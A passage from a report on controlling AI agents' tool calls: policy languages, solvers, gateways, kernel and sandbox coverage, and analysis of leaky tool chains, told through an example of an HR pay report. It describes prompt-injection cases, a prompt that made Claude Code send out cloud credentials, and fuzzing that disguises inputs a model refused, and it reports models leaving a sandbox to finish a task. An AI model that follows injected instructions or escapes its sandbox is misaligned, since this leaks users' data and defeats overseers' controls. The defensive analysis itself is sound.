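The first half is default denial, which blocks any call that nobody thought about. The second half means that a prohibition overrides any number of permissions. With default denial alone, Kim's email will go out without approval if another administrator later permits HR agents to email any address, because it was refused earlier only for lack of a permission. A `forbid` on unapproved outside email would still block it. A company should therefore write its firm limits as prohibitions, even when default denial already covers them.

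The order of the rules makes no difference, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* adds that no rule can refer to another. Adding a `permit` therefore can't cause a refusal, and adding a `forbid` can't allow anything. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that Cedar's authorizer, the code that combines the rules, has these properties, but the proof doesn't cover the rules a company writes.

Cedar skips any rule that fails with an error, for example because it refers to a missing field, so a `forbid` rule that fails this way doesn't block the call. Cedar reports these errors alongside its decision, so the gateway can refuse any call that produces one.

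The email rule also fails when a mail tool accepts several addresses in one field, as many do. The text `kim@consultant.example, lee@example.com` ends in `@example.com`, so the rule permits it and Kim gets the report. The rule doesn't check the copy field either.

### Cedar and Rego

The main alternative is Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* specification lists both languages as options for its toolkit. In Rego, the same rule would be:

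```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "hr-assistant"
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.user.department == "HR"
    endswith(input.args.to, "@example.com")
}
```

In Rego, the policy author has to write the default denial explicitly. Without it, a call that matches no rule produces no result, and the gateway has to treat that as a refusal. Rego also has no built-in rule that prohibitions override permissions, so the author has to program that too.

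In return, Rego can loop through a list and check every address, which would fix the flaw in the email rule. Cedar has no loops, so the gateway would first have to reduce the list to something a rule can test, such as the set of recipient domains. Rego can also return any structured data, including a list of fields to redact, whereas Cedar returns only Allow or Deny. Rego can contact other services during an evaluation, but this makes a decision harder to reproduce.

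Cedar is the safer choice for plain yes-or-no decisions on tool calls because its defaults protect against common mistakes. Rego makes more sense when a company already uses it elsewhere or needs decisions with more than two outcomes.

### What a solver can prove

Cedar's restrictions also make it easier to analyze. AWS argues that central policies scale only if they are easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. A person can check a dozen rules by reading them, but not several hundred. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can check them all at once. The company states a property, such as "no unapproved email leaves the company", and the solver looks for a counterexample:

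Is there a request r such that allow(r) is true and safe(r) is false?

If the solver finds one, it returns the request, so the administrator can see which rule allowed it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every request the formula can describe, including those nobody tested. The same method can compare two versions of a policy set by looking for a request that the new version allows and the old one denies. It can also find a `permit` that never has an effect because a `forbid` always overrides it.

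But the solver might well miss the flaw in the email rule. If the administrator defines an internal email as one whose `to` field ends in `@example.com`, the property contains the same mistake as the rule, and the proof succeeds. The analysis can't show that the mail server splits the field at the comma. It also assumes the facts in the request are correct, so it can't detect that the directory still lists Dana in HR a month after she moved to sales.

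These two failures need different remedies. The email rule is itself wrong, so the engine lets the report out even when it applies the rule perfectly. Fixing this means reviewing the rules. The outdated directory leads to a wrong decision under a policy that may be right, so the data needs correcting.

### Turning documents into rules

Most company policies are written in prose, for example "share pay data only with approved advisers, and only as averages", and someone has to turn them into rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lets administrators write the rules themselves in Cedar or describe what they want in plain language.

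In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tried to make this translation more reliable. A language model reads the request and writes a short Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests, and finally the Nagini verifier tries to prove that the function meets the conditions.

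The weakness is that a language model writes both the function and the conditions from the same request. If the user means only current advisers but the model includes former ones in both places, the proof will succeed even though the function is wrong. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as sound as the user's check of the conditions. In their tests, the generated function alone reduced the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%. Later steps brought it to zero before the formal proof, so the tests couldn't show any added benefit from the proof.

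VeriGuard made no errors in access decisions on a hospital database benchmark. On a benchmark of web tasks with GPT-4o, its precision was 91.3% and its recall 99.0%, so about 9% of its refusals were wrong and it missed 1% of the violations.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a system that uses a model to translate a policy document into yes-or-no questions about each proposed call, code that checks dates and amounts, and a formula that combines the answers. The formula is needed because a list of separate questions can't express some rules, such as an airline policy that allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds.

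Compiling a policy can introduce small mistakes. One troubleshooting policy includes a step for enabling roaming, which doesn't apply to customers who aren't traveling. Without a special instruction, the compiler wrote a check that looked settled even if nobody had asked the customer about travel. The system also compiled 86 questions for an airline's six data-changing tools, then discarded 17 because the small model that answers them reported violations too often. Some of the discarded questions may have represented real requirements.

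Of 260 labelled calls, 101 were incorrect. Of the incorrect calls, 42 passed every compiled question, because the questions covered the airline's policy, not the customer's request. Using a more accurate model to answer the questions wouldn't have caught these calls. Similarly, in the pay report example, an email to the wrong Lee at the company would satisfy every company rule.

### Rules made for one task

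Catching an email to the wrong Lee requires rules based on the task. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent with rules about tool names and arguments. For example, a rule can allow `send_email` only when the recipient is Lee's address. When the rules change during a task, a solver checks whether the update narrows or widens what the agent may do. A company could accept narrower rules automatically and ask Dana about wider ones.

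Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, limit the language model's role further. The model doesn't decide whether a call may run. It only fills in certain facts about the call by choosing from fixed lists, and ordinary code applies the rules. Suppose hidden text on the benchmark page has made the agent address the report to a stranger. ActGov's record of the call might include:

| Fact | Value | Where it comes from |
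|---|---|---|
| `tool_allowed` | yes | The task's permissions |
| `outbound_tag` | yes | The type of tool |
| `arg_provenance` | untrusted web page | The language model's choice from a list |
| `trusted_endpoint` | no | A logical combination of other facts |

ActGov has three layers of rules. The first limits the task to the tools and resources it needs. The second contains prohibitions that always apply. One of these bars outbound actions that derive from untrusted content, so it would stop this email. The third covers uncertain cases and requires a further step, such as user approval. A language model proposes the rules before deployment, a solver searches them for counterexamples, and an administrator reviews them.

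The hidden text could still cause a wrong decision by making the model label the address as coming from Dana, because the rules would then be applied to a false fact. This gives the attacker fewer options than asking a model whether the email is safe would, since the attacker has to change one particular answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested both systems on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to find the right target for an action in outside data. The ranges cover four models, and the task figures are for runs without attacks:

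| Defense | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65–88% | 3.1–6.9% | 47–77% | 3.6–11.1% |
| Progent | 39–82% | 0–0.8% | 3–22% | 1.1–2.9% |
| ActGov | 61–76% | 0% | 43–67% | 0.4–0.7% |

The comparison gives ActGov an advantage because it developed its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases, using GPT-5.5 and human reviewers, while Progent had no such preparation. Even so, Progent completed 82% of AgentDojo tasks and ActGov 76% with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the four models when run without a defense.

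When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules from one benchmark to the other, no attacks succeeded, but the agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDyn and 22% on AgentDojo, compared with 77% and 88% without a defense. A company would therefore need many examples of its own agents' ordinary tasks before it could use rules made this way.

### Letting a model decide

Some company rules can't be checked by testing a field in the request. For example, whether an email breaks the rule "Do not send individual employees' pay outside the company" depends on its text, so a Cedar policy can't enforce that rule unless something else labels the text first.

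Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes how administrators write constraints in plain English, which a language model applies directly, without translation into a policy language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, Google's gateway sends the call, the constraints, the user's prompt and the conversation history to a policy engine. The engine's language model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the constraints. The call must pass both checks, although administrators can switch off the first. If the engine rejects the call, the gateway removes it from the model's response and gives the agent a reason.

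One of Google's examples prohibits automatic refunds above $75. AWS has a similar Cedar example with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. A model has no advantage over code that compares two numbers for rules like these, and it may occasionally get the answer wrong. The intent check is more valuable, because it can refuse an email when the user only asked for a summary of her calendar. But it can be hard to apply. Dana asked how the company's pay compares with the market and never mentioned Kim, so two careful people could disagree about whether emailing Kim matches her request. The conversation history may also contain the injected text, which exposes the judging model to the same attack as the agent.

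Google Cloud gives no error rates for the engine. It presents the engine as an addition to ordinary access rules, which the engine can't override. This is sensible, because the fixed rules can still block a call that the model wrongly approves.

Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard's generated code with a model that judged compliance directly from the same information. Both reduced attack success to zero. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the model judge. That VeriGuard configuration also told the agent which policy it had violated and asked for a new plan. When VeriGuard simply blocked the action, agents completed only 38.1% of tasks. Most of the advantage may therefore have come from the feedback and replanning after a refusal, rather than from using code to decide.

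*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways of applying the same policy to the same facts. The first used logical rules written in Answer Set Programming, the second used Python code with risk scores, and the third gave the policy to an open language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three classified all 20 runtime scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so this mostly confirms that all three implementations matched the specification.

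The differences appeared when the explicit rules were removed from the language model's prompt and the facts stayed the same. The model then wrongly blocked four scenarios and missed one violation. The published scores imply that only six of the 20 scenarios should have been allowed, so the model blocked most of the legitimate ones. It couldn't work out what the company wanted from the facts alone.

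They also used the three methods to vet 16 tools before use, half of them malicious. With the most detailed evidence, including an analysis of the tools' source code, the results were:

| Method | Harmless tools rejected | Malicious tools not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Python code | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Language model | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The language model did as well as the logical rules. The Python code, which is as deterministic as the rules, rejected more than half of the harmless tools. Deterministic checks still make mistakes, but these are easier to find and fix because the check gives the same answer every time.

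### Simple checks that raised task success

Security rules usually make an agent somewhat less useful, but they can also make it more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy prohibited it. In 78% of the observed failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

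Reddy and colleagues added four short checks that read the database before the agent changed it. One blocked the agent from canceling reservations that weren't eligible for cancellation. When a check blocked a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else. With GPT-4o mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs on the same tasks showed a similar gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test.

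They then compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task, including refusals by a fifth check that they left out of the main test:

| Check | Refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reservation eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 20 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 40 |
| Does the change comply with basic-economy rules? | 18 | 3 |
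| Does the passenger count stay the same? | 9 | 0 |

In total, 63 of 320 refusals were wrong, or about 20%. This isn't comparable with AEGIS's false-stop rate of 1.2%, which is a share of harmless calls rather than of refusals. Nearly all the improvement came from the cancellation check. The baggage check was as deterministic as the others, but almost all its refusals were wrong, so the fault was in the rule or its code.

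The cancellation check was particularly effective in a task where the customer lied to get a prohibited cancellation. Agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while each configuration without them succeeded at most once in 16. The check looked up the booking in the database, so the customer's claims did not affect the result.

The benefit depends on whether the tools already enforce the rules. In a retail test where the tools already refused prohibited changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug in one check blocked corrected requests. A company that controls its own tools can often put the rule inside the tool and avoid a second copy.

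*Think Before You Act* found a similar pattern on the same airline tasks with GPT-4.1. Success was 50% with no checks, 68% with code checks alone, 57% with model-answered questions alone and 72% with both. Each configuration ran only once on 50 tasks, so the four-point gap between code checks alone and both together is two tasks. JevAct also lets a call through unchecked after two refusals, which may be acceptable for improving an agent's accuracy but not for stopping Dana's email.

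A company can also find wrong refusals by evaluating a policy without enforcing it, which AWS's gateway supports. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a report of the calls that access controls would have blocked if enforced. Such a report can reveal a rule like the baggage check within days, but it leaves out every call the policy would have allowed, including violations. To find those violations, the company has to test the policy with calls it already knows should fail, such as an email addressed to both Kim and Lee.

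## Actions a gateway does not see

A policy engine can only decide on calls that reach it. The rule about outside email may be correct and pass its tests with Kim's address, but it has no effect on a message sent by another route. A harness usually runs on an ordinary computer, where it can start programs, write files and open network connections without going through the gateway.

### Four routes for the pay report

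Suppose `hr-assistant` runs on a company server and has finished the report. The text could leave in at least four ways:

| Route | What happens | What the gateway receives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote tool call | The harness sends a `send_email` call over HTTP | The tool, the recipient and the text |
| Local child process | The harness starts a mail tool on the same machine and passes it the text through a pipe | Nothing |
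| Direct file write | A tool inside the harness saves the report in a folder shared with Kim's firm | Nothing |
| Direct network connection | A script written by the agent uploads the report to a website | Nothing |

The email rule applies only to the remote tool call. If the other routes are open, the gateway does not meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the reference monitor.

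Local child processes are common because MCP lets a harness start a tool server and communicate with it over standard input and output (stdio). An employee can add such a server to the harness's settings purely for convenience, and it will run without appearing in the gateway's registry or logs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating local servers like any other software a user might install, with administrators deciding which ones to enable. This works only if employees can't change which servers are enabled.

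### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies which actions a control can check from each position. It lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, and eight deployment configurations. One has no control, three use a gateway, and three put checks inside the harness, one of which also uses a gateway. The last puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out file, process and network operations.

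The table gives their predictions. "Yes" means the action crosses a point where the control evaluates policy, and "no" means it bypasses the control. "Blocked" means something other than the policy, such as a firewall, stops the action. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the company connects the parts. The three harness designs share a column because their predictions are identical.

| Action path | HTTP gateway | Gateway with forced egress | Forced egress, local tools routed | Inside the harness | Kernel |
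|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | no | no | no | yes | no |
| File or network operation by a tool inside the harness | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Subprocess, such as a shell command | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Process that keeps running after its call ends | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Direct network connection | no | blocked | blocked | no | yes |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | no | no | no | no | yes |
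| Tool server over HTTP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool server over stdio | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool server over another local channel | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool server called from inside another tool | depends | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Work handed to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | yes |
| Job given to a scheduler or background service | no | no | no | no | depends |
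| Model output acted on without a tool call | no | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | no | no | no | no | yes |

A plain HTTP gateway checks one path unconditionally. Forced egress makes the gateway the only way out to the network, which blocks direct connections but adds no checks. Routing local tool servers through the gateway raises the number of checked paths to three. Controls in the harness check five paths, and a kernel control could check 13.

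Five paths bypass every gateway and harness design (every placement below the kernel): direct operations by tools inside the harness, processes that outlive their call, local helper programs, scheduled jobs, and requests from tool servers. Combining gateway and harness controls therefore wouldn't check any of these paths.

Some of these predictions are less convincing than others. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-writing tool as an example of a direct operation that harness checks miss, but Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that permission rules do check the file paths those tools use. Toyoda and colleagues also predict that a gateway combined with harness checks would miss some protocol requests that a gateway alone might check. Their list of paths may also be incomplete, since they compiled it from existing harnesses, with two language models proposing and reviewing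 candidates.

### What the runs measured

The table is derived, and the experiment tested only part of it. The workload's 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, stdio tool calls, direct operations inside the harness and direct network connections. Seven actions were tool calls, and the other eight were network connections, file writes, process starts and attempts to access credentials.

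For each control, guardscope works as follows:

1. It analyzes the control's source code and predicts which paths the control can check, citing the relevant files.
2. It starts the control and the harness, then sends an action that policy must deny. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Otherwise, a control that was still starting would appear to miss everything.
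3. It replays the 15 actions through the harness without a language model, so every run is the same.
4. A separate sensor, Tracee, records what happens in the kernel.
5. It compares the control's log with the sensor's record. A denial counts only if the sensor finds no trace of the action.

The gateway and harness designs behaved as predicted on the four tested paths. Microsoft's toolkit, deployed as an HTTP gateway, recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Forced egress stopped both direct network actions, and routing local tools through the gateway extended coverage to the stdio calls. Harness checks combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions.

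The kernel control was the system from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one new process. It missed all seven tool calls and a network message sent over UDP, which ActPlane's hooks, the points where it intercepts kernel operations, don't cover.

Toyoda and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the runs confirmed their predictions for every design, including the kernel, because the table predicts that a kernel control checks HTTP and stdio tool calls. The figure of 13 paths is an upper limit for a control with all the necessary hooks, and the one product they tested covered far fewer.

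The harness and gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. The results suggest that combining them would cover 14 of the 15 actions. Forced egress should block the remaining UDP message, but nobody ran all three together.

An action can count as "checked" even if the control made the wrong decision. The faulty email rule that let the report reach Kim, for example, would count as a check. The study also didn't test policies against attackers. Its method is most useful for verifying a vendor's claims about coverage. Some vendors already publish the gaps in their coverage. HOL's *Non-coverage contract*, for instance, states that its product can't detect file edits that the Codex coding agent makes without a tool call.

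### Coverage without context

A kernel control can reach more actions than a gateway, but it has less information about each one. For the same email, the two might record:

```
Gateway:  send_email(to="kim@consultant.example", body="...")
          for dana@example.com, task pay-report-207

Kernel:   process 4121 connects to 198.51.100.7, port 443
```

The kernel record doesn't identify the tool or the session, and it includes activity from unrelated programs on the machine. Encryption also hides the message. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for runtime controls, rates kernel monitoring as the hardest type to bypass but insufficient on its own. It recommends using the kernel as a backstop for fixed prohibitions, such as blocking a known malicious address or protecting a sensitive file.

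ActPlane is designed to supply some of the missing context. A privileged process loads the company's rules before the agent starts. The agent can then add rules that translate a general instruction, such as "run the tests before committing", into particular commands, but it can't weaken the rules it started with. When ActPlane stops an action, it gives the agent the reason.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested this with 190 recorded coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. Some violations were ordinary tool calls, while others happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three controls that examined only tool calls detected 34–40% overall, but almost none of those behind a harmless-looking command.

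They also measured how often the agent either corrected a violation or finished permitted work without interference. ActPlane scored 75.8%, compared with 45.3–48.9% for the tool-call controls. Without the explanations, its score fell to 53.7% although it detected almost as many violations, so much of its advantage came from telling the agent what to fix. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sessions, mostly because its rules were too broad.

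In a second test, on 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. A model wrote the rules from task descriptions that often named the harmful action, which made writing them easier than it would be in a company. ActPlane missed outcomes such as uploads and database changes inside other services, which a gateway could check if the agent made them through tool calls.

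ActPlane added little delay, increasing the running time of a replayed agent session by 1.9% and that of a demanding software build by at most 8.4%. Deployment may be a bigger problem, since Toyoda and colleagues couldn't load it on two other versions of the Linux kernel they tried.

### Closing the other paths

A company doesn't have to understand every action to prevent it. Several remedies simply remove routes around the gateway:

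| Remedy | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny network egress | Direct connections to unapproved destinations, including from scripts and background processes | Local changes and approved destinations |
| Local tools routed through the gateway | Unchecked calls to stdio and other local tool servers | Scripts, file writes and direct connections |
| A sandbox around the whole harness | Access to files, helper programs and schedulers outside the boundary | Anything inside the boundary or deliberately shared with it |
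| Kernel hooks | Prohibited file, process and network operations that have a hook | In-memory tools, message contents and operations without a hook |
| Resources that accept only broker-held credentials | Direct access to those company systems by any path | Outside websites and data the agent already holds |

Of these, only suitable kernel hooks reliably cover requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. A company should turn off such requests unless a task needs them.

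Forced egress has to work outside the agent's control. Anthropic says network traffic can leave Claude Code's sandbox only through a local socket connected to a proxy outside it. The proxy allows connections to approved domains, and the operating system applies the same limits to every program a command starts. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the built-in proxy checks the requested host name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a company that needs to check the contents has to supply its own proxy to do so.

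This limit mattered in an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards based on the user's intent had little to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer even when Claude followed the instructions.

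Data can also leak through an approved destination. In another case, a malicious file caused Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the allowlist because the product needed it. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the session's own token, so the proxy now checks both the service and the account receiving the data. The pay-report agent needs the same precaution if its allowlist includes a file-sharing site that both employees and outsiders use.

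A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not file tools or local MCP servers, so an unregistered server would still run with the employee's ordinary access. Running the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime would also sandbox those servers. A company needs device management or software controls to make employees use one of these, because Claude Code can enforce only its built-in sandbox.

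Administrators should also check what happens when the sandbox can't start. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, the default is to show a warning and run commands without isolation, but there is a setting to refuse them instead. An agent that handles salaries should use that setting so that it fails closed, as with the gateway.

Isolation can fail, and it can also limit monitoring. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes left a sandbox to complete a task. A virtual machine gives stronger separation, but it keeps a company's security software from inspecting what happens inside. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

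Lists of forbidden commands are a weak substitute for these measures. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study of 1,709 such lists that found 69.0–98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation with access control on the same benchmark, so there is little evidence for choosing one over the other. The two also protect against different failures.

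The last remedy is to put the check at the resource. If the file store and mail server accept only credentials held by a broker or gateway, a script on the agent's machine can't use either service directly. Anthropic's cloud sessions do this for code repositories by keeping the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the sandbox. The salaries still need protection after the agent has read them, because sending them to an outside website doesn't require the company's credentials.

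For the pay report, the strongest practical setup is to run the whole harness in a container that can reach the network only through the gateway, with no lasting credentials inside and no unapproved tool servers. A kernel control can then catch some mistakes in that setup.

### Agents on another company's servers

These remedies assume that the company controls the machine. When a vendor hosts the agent, the company may control neither the network nor the software. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* proposes that vendors call the customer's policy service before every tool action and wait for its answer. The customer still has to trust that the vendor's software makes this call on every path to a tool action.

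If the vendor offers no such connection, the company can put checks only in front of its own systems. Those checks could stop a hosted agent from opening the salary spreadsheet, but not from using the vendor's email tool to send Kim any salaries that Dana had pasted into the conversation.

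## Finding dangerous tool combinations before deployment

The salaries can still leak when every tool call goes through a gateway, because a gateway usually judges one call at a time. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that produces a pay report like Dana's with four tools: `read_file`, `fetch_url`, `summarize` and `send_email`. A security team could have good reasons to approve each one. Reading files is fairly safe if nothing can leave the machine, and sending email is fairly safe if the agent has no secrets. But neither reason holds for an agent with both tools, because it can read a secret and then email it out.

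Reviewers can't check every combination of tools, since 50 tools form 2,500 ordered pairs and 6.25 million ordered chains of four calls. Invariant Labs (2025) points out that an agent may use any subset of its tools in a task, and 50 tools have about 1.1 quadrillion subsets.

### The tool graph

A more practical method is to record what each tool can do and which tools can pass data to each other:

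1. Label each tool with what it reads, changes and sends.
2. Draw an edge from one tool to another wherever the output of the first can enter the second.
3. Search for paths from sensitive or untrusted sources to sinks with serious consequences.
4. Rank the paths, repair the worst ones and search again.

The labels for the pay-report agent would be:

| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
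| `read_file` | Salaries (private) | Nothing | Nothing |
| `fetch_url` | Web pages (untrusted) | Nothing | The web address, to an outside server |
| `summarize` | Whatever text it receives | Nothing | That text, if an outside company runs the service |
| `send_email` | Nothing | Dana's sent mail | Any text, to any address |

`fetch_url` counts as a way out too, because the web address can carry salaries.

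All four tools accept free text, and the model sees each result before it writes the next call, so any tool can feed any other. Tools can also pass data through storage, so the graph needs edges for those transfers too. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three tools that are harmless individually but together leak an API key. One saves the key in shared memory, another copies that memory to a log file, and the last uploads the log to a debugging service.

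The search in step 3 is called reachability analysis. It starts at a source, marks every tool that can receive the source's output, and repeats this from each newly marked tool until there are none left to mark. Since it follows each edge at most once, 50 tools require at most 2,500 steps. For the pay report, the paths it finds include:

```
read_file -> summarize -> send_email    the report lists individual salaries
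read_file -> fetch_url                  salaries leave in a web address
fetch_url -> send_email                 a web page supplies the recipient
fetch_url -> read_file -> send_email    a web page picks the file and recipient
```

The last path should rank highest because a stranger can trigger it, it exposes private data, and nobody can unsend the email. Dana's task needs this path, so the company can't simply block it. The graph shows that salaries could reach the email, but only tracking the data at run time can show whether they did.

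### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If every tool can feed every other, there is a path from every source to every sink, so the result depends only on how the tools are labeled. Several methods therefore use a simple rule instead of a graph. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should not have all three of private data, untrusted content and outward communication.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names this combination and argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three properties into sending private data out. Vendors fixed most of the attacks Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data left. But they can't do this for people who combine tools from different sources, as MCP encourages. Data can also leave by many routes, and even loading an image or showing the user a link to click can carry it. The GitHub server in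 the attack that exposed a user's salary had all three properties by itself.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The pay-report agent needs this supervision because it reads web pages, reads salaries and sends email.

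Property C is broader than Willison's outward communication condition because it also covers changes such as deleting a record. Meta's rule allows A and C together, but Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts replies could publish an attacker's message in the company's name. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

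*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could be used in attacks that combine tools. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for recent posts about a conference. One post contains an instruction to read a local configuration file and email it to an address for a "security audit". An agent that complies sends the attacker the API keys in the file. The study covers public servers, so it doesn't measure how many companies have agents that combine these tools.

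### Toxic flow analysis

In July 2025, Invariant Labs, by then part of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, which looks for the trifecta in a graph of tools. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. The analysis labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then builds possible sequences and scores them. It can also use records of what agents do in production.

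A graph gives more information than the simple rule when some edges are missing. Suppose `send_email` accepts only recipients from a fixed list, and `fetch_url` accepts only a few approved addresses. Text on a web page can no longer determine who gets the report, and the agent can't put a salary table in a web address. The agent still has all three of Meta's properties, but the graph has fewer dangerous paths.

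Invariant Labs published no accuracy figures when it announced the method. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) describes it as a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but rates it only "Assess", below "Trial" and "Adopt" on the consultancy's scale.

### ChainFuzzer: running the paths

A path in the graph may not work on a real agent. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, tested this with a fuzzer, a program that tries many automatically varied inputs. It works in four steps:

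1. It scans the tools' code for risky operations, such as running commands or querying databases, and keeps only tools whose inputs can reach one.
2. It works backwards from each of these tools to others that could supply its input, directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model then discards chains that wouldn't make sense as part of a task.
3. It writes a prompt for each chain, compares the agent's actual calls with the chain, and revises the prompt until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
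4. It puts a harmful input in the user's message or in outside content that the agent reads. If the model refuses, it disguises the input, for example by encoding it or splitting it into pieces, and tries again.

ChainFuzzer was tested on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. It extracted 2,388 tool chains and got the agents to follow 2,213 of them reliably. It reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them.

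Automated checks confirmed the vulnerabilities during these runs. A database attack counted as confirmed if it produced effects such as unexpected extra rows, and a network request counted if it connected to an internal address or a designated test target. The check for command execution was weaker, because it required only that the attacker's text reach the function that runs commands. Wu and colleagues don't report that any of the applications' developers confirmed the findings. They checked 200 sampled chains by hand and found every link correct in 183, but this measured the graph's accuracy and didn't confirm the vulnerabilities.

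The total also combines 225 cases in which the user was the attacker with 140 in which the harmful input came from outside content. The second kind matters more for an agent that only trusted employees use. The results don't measure how often an agent would follow a dangerous chain on its own, because ChainFuzzer generated prompts to make that happen. Before it revised those prompts, agents followed the intended chain only 27% of the time.

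ChainFuzzer would probably miss the leak in the pay report. Its list of risky operations doesn't include sending email, and its network check isn't designed to detect private data going to an ordinary outside address. A company could still use it to look for other problems before a release, since testing averaged 3.4 hours per application.

### Errors in the graph

The analysis depends on the labels, and tool descriptions are a poor basis for them. Santra and colleagues cite studies in which 10–13% of MCP tool descriptions didn't match the code. They describe a weather tool that returns the promised forecast but also sends a credentials file to an outside server. When Ravindran and Deochake vetted their 16 tools from the descriptions alone, the logical rules classified 50% correctly, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 88% when they added records of what the tools did in test runs.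 Careless labeling can also cause errors. Jiang and colleagues tested a run-time defense that uses similar labels, and it blocked every attack when experts wrote the labels but only 27.3% of attacks when the labels were naive.

ACaM takes its labels from the source code instead. It uses fixed rules wherever possible and a language model for the rest. The model can mark a data channel as more sensitive than the rules did, but not less. ACaM labels code it can't analyze "unknown" rather than assuming it is safe. In 43 real agents, it found 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials. Santra and colleagues checked by hand that these paths existed in the code and built working attacks for ten of ACaM's findings. ACaM currently supports only Python and can't analyze a remote service unless the company has its code.

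General-purpose tools make the ranking much less useful because they connect almost everything in the graph. A shell, which runs any command, can read, change and send data by itself, and any tool that writes a file can feed it. Labeling the shell by what its sandbox permits works better. If the sandbox blocks the network and the HR folder, the shell can't send the salaries out or read them from that folder.

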